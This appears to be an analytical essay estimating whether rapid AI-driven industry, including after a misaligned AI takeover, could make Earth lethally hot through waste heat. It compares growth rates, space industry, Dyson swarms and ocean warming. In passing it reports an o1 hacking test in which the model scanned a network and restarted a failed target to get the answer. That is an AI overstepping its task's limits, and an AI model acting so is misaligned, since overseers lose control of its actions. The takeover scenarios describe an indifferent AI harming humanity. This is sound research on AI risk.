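The scenario's other technical assumption is the power density of nanotechnology. The forum estimate of 16 kilograms of machinery per person to melt the ice caps depends on the same 10 kilowatts per kilogram that Freitas assumed in 1999. His later paper on gray goo, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, says that nanomachine designs typically need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. If the machines are about as dense as water, the same heat could come from 160 grams per person at the top of that range or 1.6 tonnes at the bottom.

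Foresight Institute's *More energy* goes far beyond this range, claiming that a nanotechnological motor of one cubic millimetre could deliver a megawatt. But it concludes that nanotechnology is likely to be "energy-starved for the foreseeable future", since people could build machines able to use far more power than anyone could supply. This undercuts the forum estimate as an argument about heat, because sixteen kilograms of machines would consume ten kilowatts per kilogram only if a power plant supplied the energy.

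The machines' heat would also take a long time to melt the ice on land. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 3 watts per square metre, slightly more than the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have already added to the atmosphere. Melting all the ice takes roughly 9 × 10²⁴ joules. That would take nearly two centuries if all the heat went into the ice, and longer in practice because most of it would go elsewhere.

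Work on building with individual atoms is at a very early stage. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface and adding more pairs to build short chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, describes adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network that Freitas helped found, still describes its desktop factory as "proposed".

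Sixteen kilograms of carbon contains about 4 × 10²⁶ pairs of atoms. No laboratory could place that many pairs one at a time, so the scenario requires machines that build more machines, and it depends on how fast they can do so.

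## How soon would the heat become deadly?

The ten doublings in a thousandfold rise take ten years if industry doubles its energy use every year, and ten months if it doubles every month. At 3% a year, nearly twice the growth rate of 2025, each doubling takes about 23 years and the whole rise takes 234. In general,

t = D × log₂ M

where D is the doubling time and M is the multiple of today's energy use at which the heat kills.

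If energy use grows exponentially, people can disagree widely about how much heat is deadly and still roughly agree on the date. In the simple heat equation, biodiversity may collapse at 540 times today's energy use, and the average surface temperature reaches 100 °C at 11,000 times. The second level is about twenty times the first, which is a little over four doublings. Efficiency has a similarly small effect. Machines that did the same work with a tenth of the energy would delay the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 78 years at 3% annual growth and a little over three months if industry doubles monthly.

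Past growth has been much slower than the scenario requires. Balbi and Lingam put world energy use at about 6,000 terawatt-hours in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022. That is about five doublings in 222 years.

All these calculations give the date at which industry reaches a certain power. The surface would heat up later, because the oceans warm slowly.

### Centuries at the present pace

Balbi and Lingam's limit of roughly a thousand years assumes that energy use grows by 1% a year, and it is counted from the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for humanity. Starting from 2025 consumption, 1% growth would reach their level for a possible collapse of biodiversity in about 630 years and their moist-greenhouse level in about 850. At 2% a year, about the average for the industrial era, it would take about 320 and 430 years. They also cite climate models in which waste heat alone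 adds up to 1 kelvin over the next century if present growth continues.

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a preliminary discussion paper, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) uses a calculation that he credits to the physicist Tom Murphy. It starts from 18 terawatts and assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year. At that rate, energy use would be a thousand times higher after about 300 years, and the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C after about 414. Neither calculation requires the growth to come from AI, misaligned or otherwise.

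### Decades if AI drives demand

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) did the same kind of calculation with a faster growth rate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. Their "Kelvin Limit" is the point at which waste heat heats the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, or 100 °C. The time to reach it is k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k is about 10. This gives 1,000 years at 1%, 333 at 3% and 67 at 15%, the rate at which they say AI's electricity demand has grown over the past five years. They assume only that demand for AI keeps growing, without an AI takeover.

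A value of 10 for k implies that the calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect. With the Earth's real average temperature of 288 kelvin, k is 9.3 and the limit is reached in 62 years instead of 67. Leaving out the greenhouse effect doubles the power needed to reach the limit but delays the date by only five years.

Nachtrieb and Smith's choice of what grows at 15% matters much more. They estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but they get 67 years by applying AI's growth rate to all 633 exajoules of the world's yearly energy use. If only AI's consumption grew at 15%, from roughly 1.5 exajoules a year, reaching the same limit would take about 107 years. They do treat AI separately in a computer simulation, where all other energy use grows at 2%. Demand in the simulation keeps rising until the deuterium runs out in 2200, about seventy years after the Earth would have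 passed the Kelvin Limit.

The computer engineer David Rosenthal (2026), in *The Kelvin Limit*, a blog post about their paper, calls 67 years an upper bound because people would die well before the surface reached 373 kelvin. At 15% growth, the thousandfold level arrives sooner, after 46 years. He also suggests that the energy needed to build data centres would bring the date closer, but he treats the starting demand as that of data centres alone, and it already includes all the energy the world uses. The 67-year figure is an upper bound only if one accepts 15% growth in all energy use.

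Naudé assumes even faster growth in his second calculation, where a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and the surface reaches 100 °C either 26 or about 30 years after the superintelligence is invented. He gives both figures because of a slip. To convert economic growth into energy growth, he multiplies 35% by 0.9, which makes 31.5%, but he writes the answer as 35%. Energy growth of 31.5% gives 30 years, and 35% gives nearly 27. The 0.9 is also questionable because Naudé describes it as a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much energy use rises when the economy grows.

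Naudé suggests that superintelligence may arrive in 2027, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they later moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. That would shift Naudé's date from about 2057 to 2064.

Naudé's superintelligence could overheat the planet by making the economy grow, even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. He notes that the Earth would probably be too hot for people long before the surface reached 100 °C. At 31.5% growth, a thousandfold rise takes 22 years. He speaks of boiling the oceans in 26 years, but they would need at least another decade of the same growth to reach boiling point.

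### Years or months if machines build machines

An economy whose machines could build all the machines it needed might grow much faster than 35% a year. The researcher Carl Shulman described one in the 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. ("AGI" here means AI that can do everything the most productive people can.) He compared human energy use, about 10¹³ watts, with the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. He said that harvesting 5 or 10% of that sunlight would bring energy use close to the limit of what the Earth can sustain. It would supply about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 artificial minds as efficient as a human brain or 10,000 robots as efficient as a human body.

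Five to ten percent of the sunlight averages 20 to 39 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface, or roughly 500 to 1,000 times present energy use. If fusion supplied that much power, the Earth would warm by about 6 to 11 kelvin, according to the simple heat equation. The efficient solar panels Shulman had in mind could add much less heat, so his energy budget is plausible for solar power but dangerously high for fusion.

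The introduction to the interview describes waste heat as the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around. It also suggests that doubling every few months could be conservative, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days. It gives no date for lethal warming, but if "a few" means three, a thousandfold rise would take two and a half years from the time the machines could copy the whole economy. Shulman assumes no takeover, so in his account the machines work for people, and the heat gives their owners a reason to move industry off the planet.

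Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate the doubling time in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories that need no human labour would follow, and eventually nanotechnology. Using two methods, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

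The first estimate uses American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note misprints both figures as billions, which doesn't affect their ratio.) If all of that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. According to the note, better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four.

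The second estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did six times the work of a human labourer would take about five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, which take a year or two to build, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human mental work shortens it to about a year.

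The doubling time is uncertain. The paper's main text gives it as "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". If it is three years, ten doublings would take thirty years.

They also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, they think the robot growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Starting from a one-year doubling time, ten doublings would then take between two and six years. They suggest doublings in days or weeks as an upper limit on speed, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses fruit flies as a guide to peak speed, and considers an initial doubling time of months possible if factory construction is not a bottleneck.

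However, robots now use only a tiny fraction of the world's energy. Davidson and Hadshar say that manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. At 100 watts each, 100,000 robots would use 10 megawatts. Their number would have to double about 21 times to match the world's present energy use, and about 31 times to reach a thousand times that level. If the number doubled every year, 31 doublings would take 31 years, but if growth sped up as Davidson and Hadshar expect, they would take only two to eight. Converting existing factories to make robots would save some of that time.

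In another appendix, they estimate how fast the robots would be doubling when they reached the largest number the Earth could support. They assume the robots could use 5% of incoming sunlight, or 10¹⁶ watts, enough to run 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times as many as exist now. At that point the doubling time would be a few days on their conservative assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones and less than a second on their aggressive ones. No factory could copy itself in under a second, which is a good reason not to trust a learning curve over a billionfold expansion. The 5% is a limit on the energy supply rather than on heat. If the same number of robots ran on fusion power, they would warm the planet by about 6 kelvin.

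Kokotajlo's forecast, unlike these, involves a misaligned AI. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with him, compares the rapid build-up of a robot economy to the conversion of civilian factories in wartime. Superintelligences would control robots like today's best, or coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Kokotajlo expects this to lead by default to takeover and human extinction. The Irish Examiner reports that in one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, so the motive is space rather than heat.

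In the forum exchange about boiling oceans, a participant said Kokotajlo thought energy use would probably rise a thousandfold at some point in the 2030s, but gave no growth rate. For the rise to be complete by the end of 2039, energy use would have to double every 16 months starting now, or every year starting in 2030. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would double yearly at first, so the forecast is not outlandish if one accepts their premises, but it requires the whole energy supply to grow that fast.

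### Why the dates differ so much

For each estimate, the table compares the time given for reaching its own heat limit with the time energy use would take to grow a thousandfold at the same rate. For the last two rows, I picked a single doubling time from the range given.

| Estimate | Growth in energy use | Time to its own heat limit | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balbi and Lingam | 1% a year | up to about 1,000 years, from 1800 | 690 years |
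| Naudé, present trend | 2.3% a year | 414 years | 300 years |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 15% a year | 67 years | 46 years |
| Naudé, with superintelligence | 31.5% a year | 30 years | 22 years |
| Forethought, initial speed | doubles every year | none given | 10 years |
| 80,000 Hours | doubles every three months | none given | 2.5 years |
| Forethought, top speed | doubles every week | none given | 10 weeks |

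Using the thousandfold level instead of the 100 °C limit shortens the estimates based on that limit by about a third at most. Differences in growth rate make the times in the last column range from ten weeks to nearly seven centuries. Almost all the disagreement about dates therefore comes from disagreement about how fast industry can grow, and a takeover would affect the date only if it changed that speed.

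### Has the Earth already passed its limit?

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give an earlier date than any of these. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, they claim that the Earth has already passed "the heat dissipation threshold required for long-term ecological stability" and that 6.5 years remain before critical damage. They do not assume a misaligned AI. Their preceding paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), described an absolute ceiling on the heat the Earth can shed but gave no figure for it.

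Zhu and Zhu assume the world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of global warming, and calculate that closing the gap would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the gap would close in 6.5 years.

The 0.04 watts per square metre from human energy use is roughly 3% of the imbalance. Zhu and Zhu accept that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's heat is now a minor factor, but their equation sets the imbalance equal to the heat from AI plus the heat from other human activity, minus whatever AI saves. The equation cannot be right, because the measured imbalance is about 36 times all the heat that people release. If today's waste heat were the only source and none of it escaped to space, it would take nearly 240 years to close the gap.

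In Zhu and Zhu's worst case, AI shortens the 6.5 years to four or five. To do that through waste heat alone, AI would have to release, on average over those years, 11 to 23 times as much heat as all human energy use does today. The period ends when warming reaches 1.5 °C, which they treat as the trigger for an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem. Balbi and Lingam's lowest danger level is a rapid rise of about 6 kelvin. The Earth's current heat gain is evidence about greenhouse gases and doesn't show that waste heat has reached a dangerous level.

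### What could slow the doublings

Industry could run short of materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that 3.6 billion megawatts of solar power, about 190 times today's energy use, would require 20 billion tons of copper. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and at that rate they would take nearly nine centuries to supply it. But engineers could use aluminium for much of the wiring, and mining might grow too. If copper production doubled every year, mines would supply the 20 billion tons in about ten years. So the objection depends on whether mining can grow as fast as manufacturing.

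Forethought's note warns that robots could improve quickly while some other kind of machinery or infrastructure held growth back. Suppose the number of robots could double every month, but the number of power plants only every two years. Once the robots had used up the spare electricity, the economy's energy use would double every two years, and a thousandfold rise would take twenty years instead of ten months.

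Construction takes time as well. Davidson and Hadshar say that doubling the robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, about fifty times faster than now. Shulman responds to doubts about construction by pointing out that the world already builds vastly more than it did when about ten million people lived on Earth with stone hand axes. More robots also means more builders. He adds that laws hold back a lot of construction in rich countries, whereas places such as China and Dubai have built cities very quickly. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the total amount of construction could never be so large. It is weaker on speed, because the growth since the Stone Age took thousands of years, and a larger workforce does not necessarily finish any one factory sooner.

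People may also be slow to let machines take over their work. The forum post *I think the gap between AI R&D being 99% automatable and being actually automated will be approximately one day* drew a sceptical reply that put the likely gap for business in general at about a decade, give or take five years, because of legal requirements and resistance from the people being replaced. The same discussion includes the view that a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years is "really wild". If industry doubled every year, a thousandfold rise would take about ten years, so a ten-year delay before it started would double the total time. But an AI that had already taken over would not need planning permission or its workers' consent, so the objection applies mainly to estimates in which people stay in charge.

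Much the same is true of the brakes that Nachtrieb and Smith list: rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training AI models to running them, and a supply of human-written training data that could run out by 2032. Expensive electricity might stop a company from building another data centre because its customers wouldn't pay the extra cost. An AI building for its own purposes would have no customers to lose, but it would still have to obtain the power.

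A misaligned AI that took power would still depend on human workers for its electricity and spare parts until its robots could keep the whole supply chain running. Another forum critic of fast-growth scenarios points out that robots would have to build and run power plants, mines, chip factories and robot factories reliably, including in situations they had never met before. The critic also finds the forecasts somewhat circular, because they use rapid expansion by robots to justify the growth in computing that is supposed to produce better AI.

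## Would industry move into space before it overheated the Earth?

An AI that could build mines, power plants and robot factories without human help could also build them in space. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, over three billion times as much as the Earth absorbs. Fusing all the deuterium in the sea would release only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 11 hours. An AI trying to get as much energy as possible would therefore aim to capture the Sun's light, and a few years of rapid building on Earth would add very little to its total.

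Heat would also be easier to shed in open space, where every machine can carry its own radiator. After the ten doublings that would wreck the biosphere, industry would need another 34 to match the Sun's output, and nearly all of those would have to happen off the Earth whatever the AI does on it. Shulman also thought the heat limit would push industry off the planet. If the AI has to leave anyway, it seems to gain little by overheating the Earth first.

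### How much time overheating the Earth would save

Eli Tyre, who writes *Eli's shortform feed* on LessWrong, asked where the talk of boiling oceans came from. The participant who told him that fusion could boil the seas also estimated how much time an AI would save by doing it. He thought a technologically mature civilisation would boil the oceans if it wanted to expand its energy and computing as fast as possible, but he expected this to save several years at the very most. His median guess was several days, which he called virtually no time, though a few months seemed plausible to him. He gave no calculation for these guesses.

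He gave three reasons for expecting the oceans to survive. A saving this small would matter only to an AI that was fighting a rival or was both very ambitious and very impatient. People would probably care about the oceans, and he thought their preferences would have some influence even after a takeover. He also expected that by the time anyone could boil an ocean, better ways of negotiating and making binding commitments would have brought world peace.

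A simple model gives a sense of what his numbers require. Suppose an AI has reached the dangerous level of industry on Earth. It can ship a fixed share of that industry into space now, or let it double n more times on Earth and then ship the same share of a much larger total. The second plan saves

time saved = n × (D_space − D_Earth)

where D_space and D_Earth are the doubling times in the two places. If factories double equally fast in both, overheating the Earth saves nothing at all. It pays only while building on Earth is faster.

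Ten is a generous value for n, because industry would then use a million times as much energy as today, and the Earth would have to glow at about 900 kelvin to shed the heat. With ten doublings, a saving of five days means that space factories take only half a day longer to double than factories on Earth. A saving of three months means nine days longer, and a saving of five years means six months longer. The participant's median guess therefore implies that the AI is almost as good at building in space as on the ground. That is reasonable for a mature technology, but not for the first years of an industry that has only operated on Earth.

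A few days could still matter to an AI that planned to settle other galaxies, because the universe is expanding and the region a spacecraft can ever reach is shrinking. In another LessWrong discussion, someone used the chatbot Claude to estimate that a two-year delay would put 0.00000004% of the universe out of reach, and a rough check gives about the same answer. Even so small a loss would make an AI prefer to hurry if it cared about distant galaxies and not at all about people. The participant's first reason is therefore weaker than it looks, since a small saving of time is a good reason to spare the oceans only if the AI has some other reason, however slight, to want them left alone.

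His third reason, which is more speculative, is that if several AIs were competing, each might fear that pausing for even a few days would let another get ahead. Commitments that all of them could verify would remove that fear, but nobody has shown that such commitments are possible.

### Why expansion would start on Earth

Yudkowsky has given a similar account of the motive. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, the hosts ask him why an AI could not just blast off and leave people alone. He replies that it could if it wanted to, but using up the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface would let it colonise the universe "slightly earlier". He agrees that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them. He and the LessWrong participant both think the AI would save little time, but they disagree about whether it would have any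 reason to give up that time.

An AI that had just taken power would also have to carry out its first doublings on Earth, because all the factories, mines, power plants and skilled workers it could build with are there. With monthly doublings, the heat would become dangerous in ten months, which leaves little time to design, launch and land factories and get them working without air, water or nearby suppliers.

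Industry could take a long time to move into space, even though the Moon is close and NASA designed a self-copying lunar factory in 1980, according to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how a civilisation might spread between galaxies. In the same year Freitas, who later worked out the heat limit for nanorobots, designed a self-copying space probe using deliberately cautious assumptions. Its 500-ton factory would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. At that speed, space industry would grow too slowly to help avoid overheating the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of only 30 grams, because an acorn weighs about a gram and can build a tree.

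A successful move into space would not cool the Earth either. An indifferent AI would have no reason to switch off a working power plant just because it had built a better one near the Sun. The power plants on Earth might supply a negligible share of its energy and still release enough heat to kill people. The off-world objection therefore holds only if the AI also stops building on Earth before the heat becomes lethal, or never builds that much here.

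### Computers in orbit

Companies are already planning to move some computing into space, though not because of waste heat. SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google has announced a project of its own. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) examines the economics, assuming that demand keeps growing but AI does not transform the economy.

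Space is attractive to industry because a solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. But launching it is expensive, at roughly $1,500 per kilogram by Forethought's estimate. Continuous solar power in orbit would cost about the same as off-grid power on Earth if launches cost $250 per kilogram, and a whole data centre would break even at around $100 per kilogram.

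| One gigawatt of computing | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of every cost estimate, so even very cheap launches would save only about a fifth. Nobody could replace broken chips in orbit, and Forethought assume that an orbital data centre would lose 9% of its computing power each year. Orbital computing also depends on SpaceX's Starship rockets, each of which would have to fly about ten times to bring launch costs down to $100 per kilogram. Forethought conclude that orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s.

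A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Will we really put data centers in space*, thought the estimate was too favorable to orbital data centers because satellites need propulsion, navigation and links to one another, which make them far more complex than modular buildings. The reader also disputed that companies would escape regulation by moving to space, since they can choose among many jurisdictions on the ground but have far less choice over launches and radio spectrum.

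Cooling is one of the easier problems with running computers in space, although people often assume they would overheat without air to carry the heat away. Forethought estimates that lightweight radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for those on the International Space Station. The radiators would make up only 2 to 5% of the total cost. Nobody has yet used radiators this good at the necessary scale, but if they work, overheating would not stop an AI from moving its computers into space.

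But satellites built on Earth and launched by rocket cannot replace a planet's worth of industry. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches put about 4 gigawatts into orbit in 2031. At that capacity per launch, reaching a thousand times today's energy use would take some five billion launches. Some of the heat from low orbit would also still reach the Earth. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, the Earth fills about 30% of all directions, so a radiator that emitted equally in every direction would send about 30% of its heat to the Earth. Turning the panels edge-on to the Earth could avoid most of this. To achieve the billionfold growth described in the objection, the AI would need to make its machines from material already in space.

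### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose building a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Huge, lightweight mirrors orbiting at about Mercury's distance from the Sun would focus sunlight onto engines and solar cells, which would beam a third of the energy back to Mercury's surface. Machines there would use the energy to mine more of the planet and launch the material into space to make more mirrors.

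The plan to turn Mercury into solar collectors starts with one square kilometre of panels, which would supply about 3 gigawatts at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A tenth of the power goes into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, a seventh of what it takes on Earth. Half of the material is usable for collectors, and processing it and moving it into place takes five years. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more. Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

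The timetable depends heavily on those five years of processing. If machines could do the work in a month, the same feedback would use up Mercury in about two years, provided nothing else slowed the process. One forum participant calculated that a colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would grow as massive as Mercury in about four years. But another estimated an 80% chance that physics rules out machines that can copy themselves fast enough for such schedules.

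Heat, however, would get in the way of dismantling Mercury. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that by the end of the project, a good part of the Sun's power would be going into one small planet. If all of it turned to heat there, the surface would reach 97,000 kelvin. Most of Mercury's rock and iron melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the best heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000, so the launchers would melt long before the planet was gone.

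The next table shows how long the work takes if Mercury's surface must stay below a given temperature. It uses the post's method, in which half the energy lifts material and half becomes heat. The last column is for a much lighter swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate an average mirror thickness of half a millimetre from the amount of metal available, but they say the mirrors would most likely be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. About 10²¹ kilograms, or 0.3% of Mercury, should be enough for this lighter swarm.

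| Highest surface temperature | All of Mercury | 0.3% of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 69 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 4 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 3 months |

If only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, disassembly could take up to nine times longer. So the post is right that nobody could take the whole planet apart in 31 years this way. But an AI would not need the whole planet, and the post suggests lighter collectors and asteroids as alternatives. The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, enough for two of the lighter swarms. Asteroids are also easy to lift material from and can cool separately.

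The early years of the project matter most for the Earth. According to the blog post, the paper's graph shows that the swarm needs about a decade to reach 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, around 340 times humanity's present energy use. An industry on Earth that doubled every year would get there in eight and a half years. So even if the AI began on Mercury at once, industry in space would not clearly reach that level before industry on Earth did.

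Faster machines on Earth would widen the gap. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could build and that could double in weeks. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm doubles every six to eight months on average. If industry on Earth doubled monthly, ten more doublings would save the AI between four and six years, close to the upper limit of "several years" in the LessWrong exchange. However, this compares advanced robots on Earth with much slower processing in space, and most of the saving would disappear if the AI had the same robots in both places.

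Epoch AI's main complaint is that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but rarely about how difficult a Dyson swarm would be to build. Binder's study is the only public example Epoch AI could name that combines detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. The guesses of days or months saved rest on even less analysis.

### What a swarm would do to the Earth

A swarm between the Earth and the Sun would block our sunlight. A reader of Forethought's newsletter has calculated how this would happen if an AI followed Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Sunlight on Earth hardly changes for the first 27 years and then falls by a few percent in the 28th. Most of the loss comes in the last two or three years, because the swarm grows exponentially. Plants stop growing, the Earth's surface freezes within months, and the oceans take centuries to freeze.

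The dates are probably too early, because they match the years in which material leaves Mercury. The machines then need up to five more years to turn the last of it into mirrors and put them in place. There would still be a long wait followed by a rapid loss.

Whether the Earth would freeze is more doubtful. In this design, two thirds of the energy the swarm collects becomes waste heat straight away, and the swarm has to radiate that heat outward as infrared. The Earth lies outside the swarm. If the heat left equally in all directions, two thirds of the Sun's output would supply an average of 227 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the 235 that the Earth absorbs from sunlight now. Water, ice and clouds absorb most infrared, so the planet could stay about as warm as before, in permanent darkness. It would freeze only if the AI sent the heat elsewhere, for example by pointing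 the swarm's radiators above and below the plane in which the planets move.

Losing visible light would end outdoor farming even without the cold. But this is a different disaster from boiling oceans, and heat from industry on Earth would partly offset the cooling. If the AI directed its heat away from us and industry on Earth used a thousand times today's energy, the surface would be at about −90 °C, according to the simple heat equation with its greenhouse correction. To keep a sunless Earth at its present temperature, the machines would need to release more than 6,000 times as much heat as people do today.

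### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues against the claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else for them to use. Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, make this claim.

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would hardly notice losing $77 but still won't send it to you unless he wants to. In the same way, an AI with a whole solar system would still be slightly better off with our sunlight than without it, and would leave a gap for us in its swarm of solar collectors only if it cared about something on Earth.

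Yudkowsky compares people paying the AI for sunlight to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, which works only if he cannot get one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. The principle did not save horses once cars could do their work for less than the cost of their hay, and it does not show that people could make better use of the sunlight than the AI could.

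Yudkowsky's fraction is a minimum, because it counts only the light that would reach the Earth. The Sun is a wide disc, and collectors at Mercury's distance would have to keep clear of all of it as seen from Earth. That would mean giving up about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's fraction, equivalent to some $2.3 million of Arnault's money. Every orbit around the Sun also crosses the plane in which the Earth moves, so the collectors would have to turn edge-on or steer aside as they passed between the Earth and the Sun. Other collectors further out could recover most of the light. Either way, the loss would be a small share of the Sun's output, and whether an AI would accept it depends on the AI's values.

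Yudkowsky is right about the narrow claim he makes. In a follow-up, he says he is refuting only the step from "the solar system is large" to "an unaligned AI will leave us alone". He adds that if an AI did care about us, the solar system would not have to be large. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

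The essay also assumes that at least one AI will want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training AIs to be more persistent because persistence solves hard problems and makes money. He cites a 2024 hacking test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want to enclose the Sun. The off-world objection makes the same assumption, since an AI content with a few gigawatts would not need a Dyson swarm and would not overheat the Earth either.

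The essay gives no reason to think that heat would kill people. In its scenario, a swarm that the AI has already built in space blocks their sunlight, and the argument doesn't require any fusion plants on Earth.

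## Would the heating last long enough to kill everyone?

If overheating the Earth saves an AI only days or months, the danger might seem to last only that long. On this view, industry would reach deadly power levels shortly before it left for space, and the oceans would absorb the heat before the surface became too hot to live on. Nobody appears to have published this objection in full. It is an inference from estimates of the time saved, such as the several days suggested on LessWrong. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of self-described "low-effort notes" on the same forum, guesses that keeping people alive would slow industrial expansion by less than a month.

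### Time saved and time overheated

The heating can last much longer than the time an AI saves by building on Earth. Suppose the AI could finish its Dyson swarm on 1 June if it overheated the Earth, and on 6 June if it did not. Overheating the Earth would save five days, but if the power plants on Earth then ran for another fifty years, the heating would last for fifty years.

An indifferent AI would have little reason to turn those plants off because, as Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*, it can use both the Sun and the Earth's biosphere. The LessWrong post *Prediction* goes further, arguing that more computing power helps with almost any goal, so an uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth into a giant computer, and the heat would make biological life nearly impossible. The AI would have no plan to stop this heating.

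The objection therefore works only if industrial plants on Earth shut down soon after industry expands into space. Even if they do, the surface may already be deadly by then.

### How fast the sea warms

The more water shares the heat, the longer the planet takes to reach the temperature given by Balbi and Lingam's equation. According to *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011), wind and convection rapidly mix about the top 100 metres of the ocean, and more in winter at high latitudes. *A fractal climate response function can simulate global average temperature trends* (2011) puts the depth of this mixed layer at 50 to 100 metres. Climate modellers often replace the whole ocean with such a layer, and *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) used one 50 metres deep to simulate frozen planets thawing.

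A cubic metre of seawater takes about 4.1 million joules to warm by 1 kelvin, the value used in *Improved Representation of Ocean Heat Content in Energy Balance Models* (2019). The oceans cover 3.6 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so warming the top 50 metres by 1 kelvin takes

50 × 3.6 × 10¹⁴ × 4.1 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²² joules.

If machines released as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, this layer would warm by 1 kelvin in about a week. In a year it would warm by about 50 kelvin if no heat escaped, or about 35 kelvin after accounting for the extra heat a warmer planet radiates. At a hundred times that power, the layer would warm by 1 kelvin in less than two hours.

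The next table gives the warming of the top 50 metres of the ocean if industry starts at full power and stays there. It leaves out feedbacks from water vapour, ice and clouds. The verdicts are rough and apply to people without cooling or shelter. They use Balbi and Lingam's warming thresholds of 12 kelvin, at which large regions become too hot for mammals, and 42 kelvin, at which the whole planet becomes uninhabitable.

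| Extra power, compared with absorbed sunlight | A week | A year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth (1,000 times 2025 energy use) | 0.2 K, survivable | 6 K, many die | 11 K, many die |
| Equal | 1 K, survivable for most | 35 K, nearly all die | 54 K, all die |
| 10 times | 10 K, many die | boiling, all die | boiling, all die |
| 100 times | 60 to 85 K, all die | boiling, all die | boiling, all die |

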